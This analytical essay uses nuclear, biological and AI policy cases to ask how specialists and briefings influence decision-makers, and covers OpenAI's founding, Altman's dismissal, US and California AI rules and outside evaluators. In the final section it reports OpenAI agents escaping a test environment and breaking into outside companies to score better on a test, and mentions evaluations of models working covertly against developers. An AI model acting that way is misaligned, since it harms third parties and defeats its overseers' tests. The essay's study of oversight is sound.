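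Progress then almost stopped. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. In March 1940 Einstein wrote a second letter at Szilard's request, Sachs forwarded it to Roosevelt, and the president asked for another committee meeting. That summer the committee's chairman dissolved its technical group because Congress might object if money were wasted on the advice of recent immigrants. The work became a priority only after British scientists, who could talk to one another more freely, showed that a bomb was feasible.

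Sources disagree about how much the letter changed. The Atomic Heritage Foundation is certain that it was vital. The historian Wellerstein, in *If Einstein Had Never Been Born, Would We Still Have Nuclear Weapons?*, thinks Einstein mattered less than people assume. The American Museum of Natural History's *The Manhattan Project* takes a middle position, that the letter helped start the effort and findings from 1940 and 1941 made it a top priority. Szilard's account of the delays supports that view, even though he had every reason to give the letter more credit. The idea was also already public. In April 1939 the Washington Post had reported that physicists were debating whether an experiment might blow up two miles of landscape, as The History Reader's *Albert Einstein and the Atomic Bomb* notes. Without the letter, the British findings would probably have started an American programme in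 1941, some months behind the real one. That delay could still have mattered, because the bombs were ready only weeks before the war ended.

It is unclear whether the letter made the world safer. It warned of a German bomb, but the German programme never came close to building one, and the letter hastened the development of nuclear weapons. In the formula for nudges, its d may have been negative. Szilard could not have known this in 1939, and the warning was reasonable given what he knew then.

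By the spring of 1945, with Germany nearly beaten, Szilard wanted to warn Roosevelt that using the bomb could start an arms race with Russia. Einstein wrote him a letter of introduction, and Eleanor Roosevelt gave him an appointment for 8 May. Roosevelt died on 12 April. Szilard knew many people who could reach Roosevelt but nobody who could reach Truman. He reasoned that a project as large as the bomb must employ somebody from Kansas City, near Truman's home, and three days later he had an appointment at the White House, which sent him on to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state.

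Byrnes read the memorandum and answered each point. When Szilard said that Russia might soon have a bomb, Byrnes replied that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had told him there was no uranium in Russia. Szilard explained, correctly, that low-grade ore would do and that Russia almost certainly had some, but this made no difference. Byrnes also said that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars, and that a show of American strength might make Russia more manageable in eastern Europe. Szilard then helped to organise a petition, which also failed to stop the bombing.

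Szilard was better informed in 1945 than in 1939 and had Einstein's signature both times, but his request had changed. In 1939 he described a threat from an enemy and asked only for official attention, which required little of the government. In 1945 he asked the government to hold back a weapon on which it had already spent heavily, and Byrnes, the official he met, had another expert to believe. This fits the earlier estimate that a briefing shifts a decision requiring little commitment much more than a contested one. Another adviser in Byrnes's place would have faced the same sunk costs and heard from the same general, so replacing him would probably have changed little.

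Szilard had also changed his advice. According to the official history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, he urged the government in January 1944 to speed up work on the bomb, because the public would accept the sacrifices needed for peace only after seeing such a weapon used in war. Fifteen months later he was trying to prevent its use. An official who had heard him only once would have known only the view he held at the time.

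### Nixon gives up germ weapons

Szilard had to look for someone who knew Truman, but Matthew Meselson already knew the man he needed. Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, spent the summer of 1963 advising the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and visited Fort Detrick, the centre of the American biological weapons programme. By his later account, an officer there told him that germ weapons were attractive because they were much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson concluded instead that a country with a large nuclear arsenal had nothing to gain by developing a cheap way to kill whole cities, which poorer countries could then copy.

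Meselson spent the next six years on the problem alongside his laboratory work. In 1967 he helped present President Johnson with a petition, signed by about 5,000 scientists, for a review of policy. Johnson left the programme in place. After winning the 1968 election, Nixon chose Henry Kissinger, whom Meselson knew from Harvard, as his national security adviser. Kissinger asked for Meselson's views, and Meselson sent him papers on biological weapons and on the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using them. In November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the destruction of the stockpile and limited research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the policy to toxins, which Meselson had also urged.

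Jonathan Tucker's history of the decision, *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), shows that many people besides the scientist with a friend in the White House pushed for the same outcome. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, had asked for a review in spring 1969. The president's science advisers recommended ending the offensive programme. Members of Congress were angry about open-air testing of chemical weapons after thousands of sheep died near an Army test site in Utah in 1968. In the official review, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive capability, but the Pentagon's civilian leadership did not think the weapons had much military use.

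Nixon had the decisive role, since he could end the programme without a vote in Congress. But the officials around him would probably have led another president in 1969 to a similar, though perhaps narrower, decision. If Meselson raised the probability of a complete renunciation from 70 to 80 per cent (these figures are guesses), that was a remarkable achievement for a part-time campaigner, but it was far from decisive. The declassified records are good evidence of who argued for what, but much weaker evidence of what Kissinger would have told Nixon if he had never met Meselson.

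The decision also protected the world from germ weapons less than its supporters had hoped. It opened the way to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed and then secretly violated. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes a system that employed tens of thousands of people, much of it hidden inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. One of its chief promoters was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a distinguished biochemist, who persuaded the Soviet leadership that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. Like Meselson, Ovchinnikov was a scientist with access to his country's leaders, and he probably had more effect.

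Nobody has shown that Nixon's decision caused the Soviet expansion, and keeping the American programme would not obviously have prevented it. But V in the formula has to be the risk removed from the whole world, so the growth of the Soviet programme counts against the benefit of closing the American one. When anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, Meselson himself found the official explanation, contaminated meat, plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led the investigation that traced the deaths to a leak from a military laboratory.

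### Protest, soot and a television film

In the 1980s, influence reached leaders by so many routes at once that it is almost impossible to separate their effects. The result was the 1987 treaty in which Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their countries' land-based intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

The largest effort was the Freeze, a campaign for both superpowers to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. It began in 1980 with a short proposal by Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher who had studied military policy for years. In June 1982 it helped bring hundreds of thousands of people to Central Park in New York, and in 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution. Reagan opposed the campaign throughout and won 49 states in 1984. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), nevertheless credits public protest with pushing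 him towards negotiation. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), finds that Reagan had hated nuclear weapons for decades before the protests. If Lettow is right, the movement may have changed Reagan's political options more than his goals.

Reagan received an almost pure nudge on 10 October 1983, when he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, some weeks before its broadcast. He wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed", and that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. The film may have strengthened a feeling he already had, since he had said in 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. It is hard to find any decision that he would have made differently without the film, although people often quote the words "greatly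 depressed" as proof that it changed American policy.

Later that year Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published calculations suggesting that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause a "nuclear winter". This was a key consideration that only specialists could supply, and it implied that an attacker might starve along with the victim. Reagan mentioned the idea in an interview in February 1985, comparing it to volcanic eruptions that had brought snow in July. The following month the Pentagon accepted in a report to Congress that nuclear winter was possible, but treated it as a further reason for deterrence and missile defence, which the government already favoured. Later models predicted milder cooling, which gave sceptics an excuse to dismiss the whole subject, and scientists still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be.

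The evidence that specialists influenced a leader is stronger on the Soviet side. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Soviet archives and interviews to trace decades of contact between Soviet scientists and Western scientists, doctors and campaigners. A central figure was Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev. Evangelista partly credits this network with the Soviet halt to nuclear testing from 1985 to 1987, and with Gorbachev's decision not to match Reagan's planned missile shield, which Velikhov's group had argued would be cheaper to defeat than to copy. In 1986 Velikhov arranged for an American environmental group to install seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. This showed that outsiders could monitor a test ban, after years in which Soviet governments had resisted such monitoring.

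Evangelista also explains why the same network achieved less in some periods than in others. In a centralised state, outsiders struggle to reach the leader, but a leader they persuade can turn the idea into policy quickly. As Soviet politics opened up in the late 1980s, the reformers found it easier to be heard, but so did their opponents in the army and the weapons industry, who could now obstruct them. The studies of leaders' deaths are consistent with this, since they found the largest effects among autocrats. For a funder, this means the officials who are easiest to meet may often be the least able to change policy.

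Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), argue that explanations of this sort give ideas too much credit. The Soviet economy was falling behind and could not sustain the arms race, so any leader would have been under pressure to retreat and would have looked for advisers who could justify it. On this view, Gorbachev listened to Velikhov because the Soviet Union could afford to follow his advice. This is a serious objection, and Evangelista's archival evidence can't fully answer it, because a record of a leader following advice looks the same whether or not he had already made up his mind. But economic decline does not explain why Gorbachev chose particular steps, such as letting Americans place instruments beside a test site. His likely rivals for the leadership in 1985 were more conservative and might have put up with decline for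 another decade. Velikhov probably had more influence on how, and perhaps when, the retreat happened than on whether it happened.

### Why famous cases mislead

These four episodes help show how influence works, but there are too few of them to show how often it works. Similarly, in *Historical Case Study*, Andrew Bennett defends the study of close calls because nuclear weapons have been used in war only twice, which leaves too few cases for statistics.

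Writers choose cases that had striking endings. Suppose scientists made 500 attempts to warn governments about dangerous weapons during the twentieth century, and five worked. A book might cover all five successes and five of the more interesting failures. Its readers would see a success rate of 50 per cent, when the true rate was 1 per cent. Historians know about Fermi's failed talk to the Navy only because they care about what Szilard did next. A biologist who wrote to a minister in 1955 and received no reply probably left no record.

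Secrecy distorts the record too. The submarine commanders left the incident on B-59 out of their report in 1962 and tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years. Other officers may have prevented a launch and told nobody. Some alarming stories might also look harmless if the documents were available, as Petrov's does once you know the rest of the Soviet procedure.

Participants usually overstate their own role. Much of the evidence about Meselson and Kissinger comes from Meselson and his colleagues, and Velikhov's circle had good reason after 1991 to remember itself as the conscience of the Soviet state. The two officers, Arkhipov and Petrov, are exceptions, since other people claimed on their behalf that they had saved the world. Arkhipov said less than he could have, and Podvig does not know of any occasion on which Petrov made that claim himself.

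### Where the leaders' information came from

Except in the B-59 and Petrov episodes, the information that reached the leader originated with someone who had worked on the subject for years. Sachs needed one meeting to interest Roosevelt in uranium, but Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since the early 1930s. Meselson got Kissinger's attention with a few papers in 1969, after six years of learning about germ weapons. Outreach and expertise were complements in these cases, because an outreach campaign without such people would have had nothing to tell Roosevelt or Kissinger.

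These specialists differed somewhat from those a training programme produces. Szilard, Meselson and Velikhov were established scientists before they became advocates, and Meselson and Velikhov continued to run laboratories. Officials listened to them partly because of their other achievements or the people they already knew. A recent graduate with the same arguments would have struggled to get a meeting. This is a reason to give some senior scientists a deep knowledge of the danger without asking them to change careers, which takes far more effort than nudging a likely decision-maker but far less than training a dedicated specialist.

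Access to an expert does not ensure good advice. In the summer of 1939, Edward Teller, then a young physicist, drove Szilard to Einstein's cottage to discuss the letter. He later became the leading champion of the hydrogen bomb, and in the early 1980s he urged Reagan to pursue missile defence while other physicists were telling Gorbachev how to defeat it. Ovchinnikov knew more biology than almost anyone in the Soviet leadership and used that knowledge to obtain a weapons programme. Leaders rely on whichever specialists reach them, so if the people who study how to prevent a catastrophe are absent, the advice may come from an expert who wants to build the weapon.

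## Five episodes from AI companies and governments

Szilard warned the American government about the atomic bomb and also helped start the project that built it. This combination is common in AI. Several people who took the danger seriously before 2015 now run leading companies, so one person can be both the decision-maker and the specialist who understands the danger. The documents are more recent than those on nuclear and biological weapons, but many of the witnesses are suing one another or competing for customers.

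### A warning that helped to start a company

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said publicly in 2014 that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He had been reading *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the danger. Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, recommended the same book on his blog early in 2015. The book was probably unusually effective at influencing future decision-makers, since both men took it seriously and would soon hold decisive roles.

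On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not", according to the court-released messages in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. If AI was going to be developed anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* includes a longer extract, in which he proposes a "Manhattan Project for AI". It would hire many of the 50 or so best researchers and pay them as a start-up would, while a non-profit held the technology for the world. Altman and Musk announced OpenAI that December.

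The reasoning resembles that of Einstein's 1939 letter, with Google in the place of Germany. It differs a little from Wentworth's account, in which Musk decided that people had too little access to advanced AI, because the email is about who would develop it first. Musk gave a similar motive in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission. He told the jury that AI "could kill us all" and traced the company's origin to Google's co-founder Larry Page calling him a "specieist", as Fortune (2026) reported. A plaintiff has reason to stress his fears, but the emails from 2015 support what Musk said about the rivalry. He wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, according to messages quoted by Fortune (2024). OpenAI raised about a seventh of the $1 billion as a non-profit.

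Concern about AI also led to plans for caution. The trial exhibits described by The Verge Today include a proposal to Musk for a Safety Board, which would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. OpenAI later hired people who worked on making AI safe, including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. But the founders soon argued over who should control the company and how to prevent an AI "dictatorship", as ABC News reports in *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. OpenAI, which is a defendant in the case, says Musk walked away when he didn't get majority ownership and full control. He now runs a rival, xAI. Amodei and several colleagues left to found Anthropic, and others left to found Safe Superintelligence. Dissatisfaction with OpenAI, which was itself founded out of worry about Google, thus helped to produce three more competitors.

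Whether a cautious competitor helps depends mostly on how it affects the others. Suppose four companies each have a 50 per cent chance of holding back a dangerous system, so that all four do so about 6 per cent of the time. Worried people then start a fifth company, with an 80 per cent chance of holding back. All five now hold back 5 per cent of the time, because even a careful newcomer is one more company that might not hold back. To offset this drop, the newcomer has to raise each rival's chance from 50 to about 53 per cent. If it speeds up the race and lowers their chances to 45 per cent, all five hold back only about 3 per cent of the time.

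Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that Anthropic has had the good effect. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He admits that leading the field also speeds it up. The AI commentator thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into both races, which is not worthwhile if its own safety standards are still far too low. In the example, a rise of three points would be enough, but nobody has measured the real effect in either direction.

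Without Musk and Altman, Google and Facebook would have continued, and someone would probably have started another well-funded laboratory in time. But OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 made every large technology company hurry, and a similar product might otherwise have come a year or two later from somebody else. The warning seems to have produced both caution and competition, and neither side's claims to have been right can establish which mattered more. This is awkward for a funder because both men understood the argument fairly well, yet they responded to the danger by building, since they had the money and temperament for it. An official who read the same book would have had fewer ways to increase the danger.

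### Five days without Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board ran the non-profit that controlled the company. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman held two of its six seats, and the other four members voted Altman out. A majority required four votes, so each of the four was pivotal. One of them, Helen Toner, had worked on AI policy for years, first at Open Philanthropy and then at a research centre at Georgetown University. Her position was close to what advocates of depth hope for, because she was a dedicated specialist with a vote in a body that was supposed to put humanity ahead of investors.

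By the following Tuesday night the board had agreed to take him back. More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Other investors pressed for his return too. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter although he was one of the four who had voted for the dismissal. Toner and another of the four, Tasha McCauley, left the board.

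The directors could dismiss a chief executive, but they couldn't make anyone work for the next one. In the formula for nudges, c therefore has to include the chance that the people who must carry out a decision will go along with it. This matters more for a board that dismisses a popular founder, which needs hundreds of people to keep coming to work, than for a minister, who can refuse a permit without anyone's help.

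Brookings' *Researchers United?*, by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, uses the episode to argue that researchers have more power over AI than chief executives do, because the best researchers are scarce and a laboratory that loses them may not survive. One technologist told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number has grown, but the best still earn $5 million a year or more. He also expects researchers to use their power well, because they have less ego at stake than their bosses, have less reason to maximise the share price, and may notice flaws earlier. They could elect a board member or form a works council, through which employees advise management.

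The argument has limits, some of which he acknowledges. Perhaps no single employee can stop a release, because leaders control budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars, and when people resign in protest, others take their place. His best example also undermines his optimism about motives. OpenAI's staff used their power to restore Altman after the board dismissed him, when many of them expected to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. They may also have liked him, or distrusted a board that barely explained itself. Whatever their reasons, their power did not help the specialist on the board.

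The scarcity of AI researchers isn't permanent either. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's growing ability to build its own successors has been the main cause of faster progress since roughly the summer of 2026. If AI systems take over much of the research, researchers will have less influence each year when they threaten to resign. Anyone who hopes to restrain companies through their staff should probably not wait.

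The evidence that this episode was a test of caution against profit is weak. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust rather than worries about safety. Toner has said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, which fits a dispute about honesty at least as well as one about caution and profit. A board of ordinary investors would probably have kept Altman, so in this case who sat on the board did matter for the vote, though much less for the outcome.

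A campaign could have briefed all 770 OpenAI employees for 20 hours each in less than eight person-years, so reaching staff doesn't take a prohibitive amount of work. But few people had heard more about the dangers of AI than OpenAI's researchers, so ignorance doesn't seem to have been the obstacle.

### An order that lasted fifteen months

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required developers to tell the government when they trained models above a certain size and to share the results of safety tests. An aide, Bruce Reed, said the president had become more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. Reagan had a similar reaction to *The Day After*. Specialists supplied the contents of the order, which was more than a hundred pages long.

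Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office. His party's platform had promised to revoke it, so another Republican president would probably have done the same. Another Democratic president would probably have signed an order similar to Biden's. In democracies, the party in power can matter a lot even when individual leaders within it are nearly interchangeable.

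Part of the work continued. Under Biden, the Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute, which tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models under voluntary agreements. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reported in November 2024 that the institute and its British counterpart had tested the biological, cyber and software abilities of an Anthropic model. The new administration dropped "safety" from the institute's name, making it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but kept it testing models. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* said that the partnership had lasted more than a year, so it began under Biden. CAISI's staff had found two new flaws in one of OpenAI's products and chained them into an attack that worked about half the time.

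The office and the voluntary agreements survived, but the duty to report did not. The office and agreements gave companies free help with security and posed no political risk to the new president. Similarly, American cities mostly kept changes to letters they already sent. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, wanted Congress to formally authorise CAISI, the office's name since this administration changed it. Without that authorisation, a later administration could easily close it.

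Events then moved Trump part of the way back. In June 2026 he ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine leading models before release, apparently because of the threat of AI-assisted hacking, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). In September he rejected calls for guardrails and a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes his reason as "whoever wins AI wins". (Altman suggested in response that he could win a Nobel Peace Prize.)

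On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page White House accord. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended without signing (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). It names no government auditor and no standard method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Vice President JD Vance praised the preference for working with companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A new federal task force, announced on 4 October, has 120 days, until early February 2027,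 to report on risks and opportunities.

The accord looks much like the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained from seven companies in July 2023, which also included outside testing. After three years and a change of party, American policy had returned roughly to where it was before the order. The accord followed a summer of incidents and came from companies that had their own reasons to want it, so those who had briefed Biden's staff can't claim much credit for it. They might claim some credit for the specialists at CAISI, whose methods were ready when Trump's officials became interested.

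Turnover reduces the effect of a briefing separately from forgetting. If an official has a 15 per cent chance of leaving her post each year, there is a 20 per cent chance that she still holds it after ten years. The earlier estimate for a contested decision ten years after a briefing, if the effect fades slowly, was a shift of 0.3 percentage points. That falls to 0.06 for someone whom the funder briefed only because of her present post. The discount doesn't apply to a junior official whom the funder expects to rise, because p already includes her chance of rising.

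Turnover does more harm when power passes from one party to the other, because many officials leave at once and their successors may undo policies associated with their predecessors. If each party governs half the time, a campaign that persuades only one has at most half the effect of one that persuades both, and less if the other party reacts against it. A funder can reduce this risk by briefing both parties or by working with civil servants who stay when presidents leave. Where possible, the safest course is to put the precaution into a statute, because a president can revoke an order alone but needs Congress to repeal a law.

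### One governor, two bills

California offers the reverse of the federal case. The governor, Gavin Newsom, stayed the same and the decision changed.

In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required them to adopt safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them for serious harm. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost when smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it could give the public false confidence. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill. Musk supported it, and after it was amended, Anthropic judged that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

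Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report dangers. It leaves out the earlier bill's audits, shutdown requirement and broader liability.

Specialists helped shape SB 53. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for advice from a group of experts whose leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a public critic of the bill. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and Wiener built much of that into SB 53. Federal policy had also changed. Biden's order had been revoked, so a state law no longer duplicated federal rules, and a proposal in Congress to ban state AI laws had failed.

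Newsom may not have changed his mind about catastrophic risk. His advisers and Wiener gave him a bill that was easier for him to sign. This is much the same contrast as between Szilard's approaches in 1939 and 1945, and it suggests that a campaigner who can't change a decision-maker's beliefs may still succeed by rewriting the request. Rewriting it takes a specialist who knows which provisions matter and which can be dropped.

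The drawback is a lower V. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a governor has a 10 per cent chance of signing a strict bill and an 80 per cent chance of signing a mild one. The mild bill is the better bet if it gives more than an eighth of the strict bill's protection. SB 53 may well give that much, but one of its main requirements, that companies publish a plan, has a weakness. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with the law and kept another as its real policy. If a company known for caution treats the published plan as a formality, less careful companies surely will too.

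Newsom signed further AI bills in 2026, his last full year in office. His successor can't repeal any of these laws alone, though Congress could override them. Amodei argues that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further, and thezvi agrees about frontier models. Hashim would have accepted a narrower trade, in which Congress regulates frontier safety and states give up their power to regulate only that subject.

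Like the governor, California's attorney general has a decisive role. In November 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He didn't need a bill or Newsom's signature to do so. A campaign that had focused on the governor's office alone for two years would not have reached him.

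### Staff, chief executives and outside evaluators

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment. They had broken into at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face (a widely used host for AI models), to score better on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said this was the first breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development.

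A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Signing committed them to very little, and OpenAI issued a supportive statement (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Amodei signed on the first day. The workers were therefore not confronting their bosses, unlike in an earlier 2026 letter, in which nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist Pentagon pressure to loosen limits on military AI (TechRadar, *Hundreds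 of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that companies and governments in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that those governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He said Anthropic would take the first step whatever others did. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Altman said OpenAI would adopt such evaluators too, and that Musk also responded favourably but doubted that research itself would slow.

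Amodei says two things convinced him. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face suggested to him that a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could cause catastrophic damage. He links to the employees' letter but does not list it as a reason. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* points out that researchers had also left Anthropic and voiced fears about extinction shortly before he wrote. A chief executive may not publicly acknowledge that kind of pressure.

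His change of mind is revealing because he already knew the subject well. He had attended MIRI's strategy meeting in 2013 and had worked on AI risks since at least 2016. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. More briefings then would probably have achieved nothing. By 2026, there was an answer to his question about how to use the extra time, and there had been a frightening incident.

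Altman told people in September that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. So OpenAI might well have acted without Amodei. The incident explains why both companies felt they had to act, and staff made it easier by showing that a slowdown had internal support. Amodei added a specific commitment, made alone and in public, that his main rival could match the same day. Like Velikhov, he seems to have had more influence over the form and timing of a change than over whether it happened.

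A different chief executive might not have gone first, but Anthropic's founders left OpenAI together, so another of them would probably have held similar views. Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* to leaving the matter to any of them. Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares, and even a sincere leader in that position has reasons to favour rules that suit him. Chinese commentators made the same charge more harshly. Alberto quotes the state-run Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to exclude China from governing AI.

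A chief executive can promise access quickly, but someone has to use it. The natural candidates were a few small organisations, mostly non-profits. One was METR, which measures what AI systems can do and how they misbehave. CNBC described these organisations as a sleepy corner of the industry until two months earlier.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and that METR can dispute redactions in public. Other partners get weaker terms; SecureBio, which works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

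OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four partners and tighter limits. The table draws on Reuters for Anthropic and on the terms thezvi collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* for OpenAI.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged documents or model architecture |
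| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in its largest run of training by trial and reward | One training run in the first phase |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developers | Four months, with staff contacts that OpenAI approves |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
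| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

This falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that nobody had access to the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi considers an evaluator's main job. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo did win the useful right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will at least know what it couldn't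 examine.

As the Brookings essay foresaw, employees matter here because they can tell an outsider which questions to ask. In October OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, saying they had broken rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the team investigating the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk. If so, evaluators will learn less because of the dismissals. Three researchers have little protection compared with seven hundred, even if their skills are scarce.

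The Hugging Face investigation illustrates the shortage of specialists. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that three researchers had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than people. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the field lacked good ways to understand what many agents are doing when they work together. Apollo's team of six will have four months, or two person-years, to answer four questions about some of the most complex systems ever built.

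More time would not solve everything. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to infer much from test results about behaviour outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that adding tools and multiple agents makes the results even less dependable, and called the situation "a mess". Green-Lowe's view that AI governance has largely done its abstract research looks wrong for evaluation, since leaders agreed to let evaluators in before anyone knew how to evaluate models well.

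When the companies let outside evaluators in, competent evaluators quickly became more valuable, but training another one still takes years. Those who were ready had learned the work when few companies wanted it. Apollo Research, whose head credits its existence to the MATS training programme, shows that a fellowship can lead to work inside OpenAI in only a few steps. It is usually much harder to trace how a briefing led to a decision.

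Questions about evaluators' funding and independence remain unsettled. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for its work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody in such a role should have other significant business with the company, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. OpenAI has said it intends to invite Transluce back, and Transluce's staff will presumably want that, which gives even an honest evaluator a reason to be tactful.

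In his November essay, Amodei proposed that legislation require embedded evaluators, audits, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He said nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Until Congress passes such a law, the evaluators' access depends on Amodei and Altman, or whoever replaces them.
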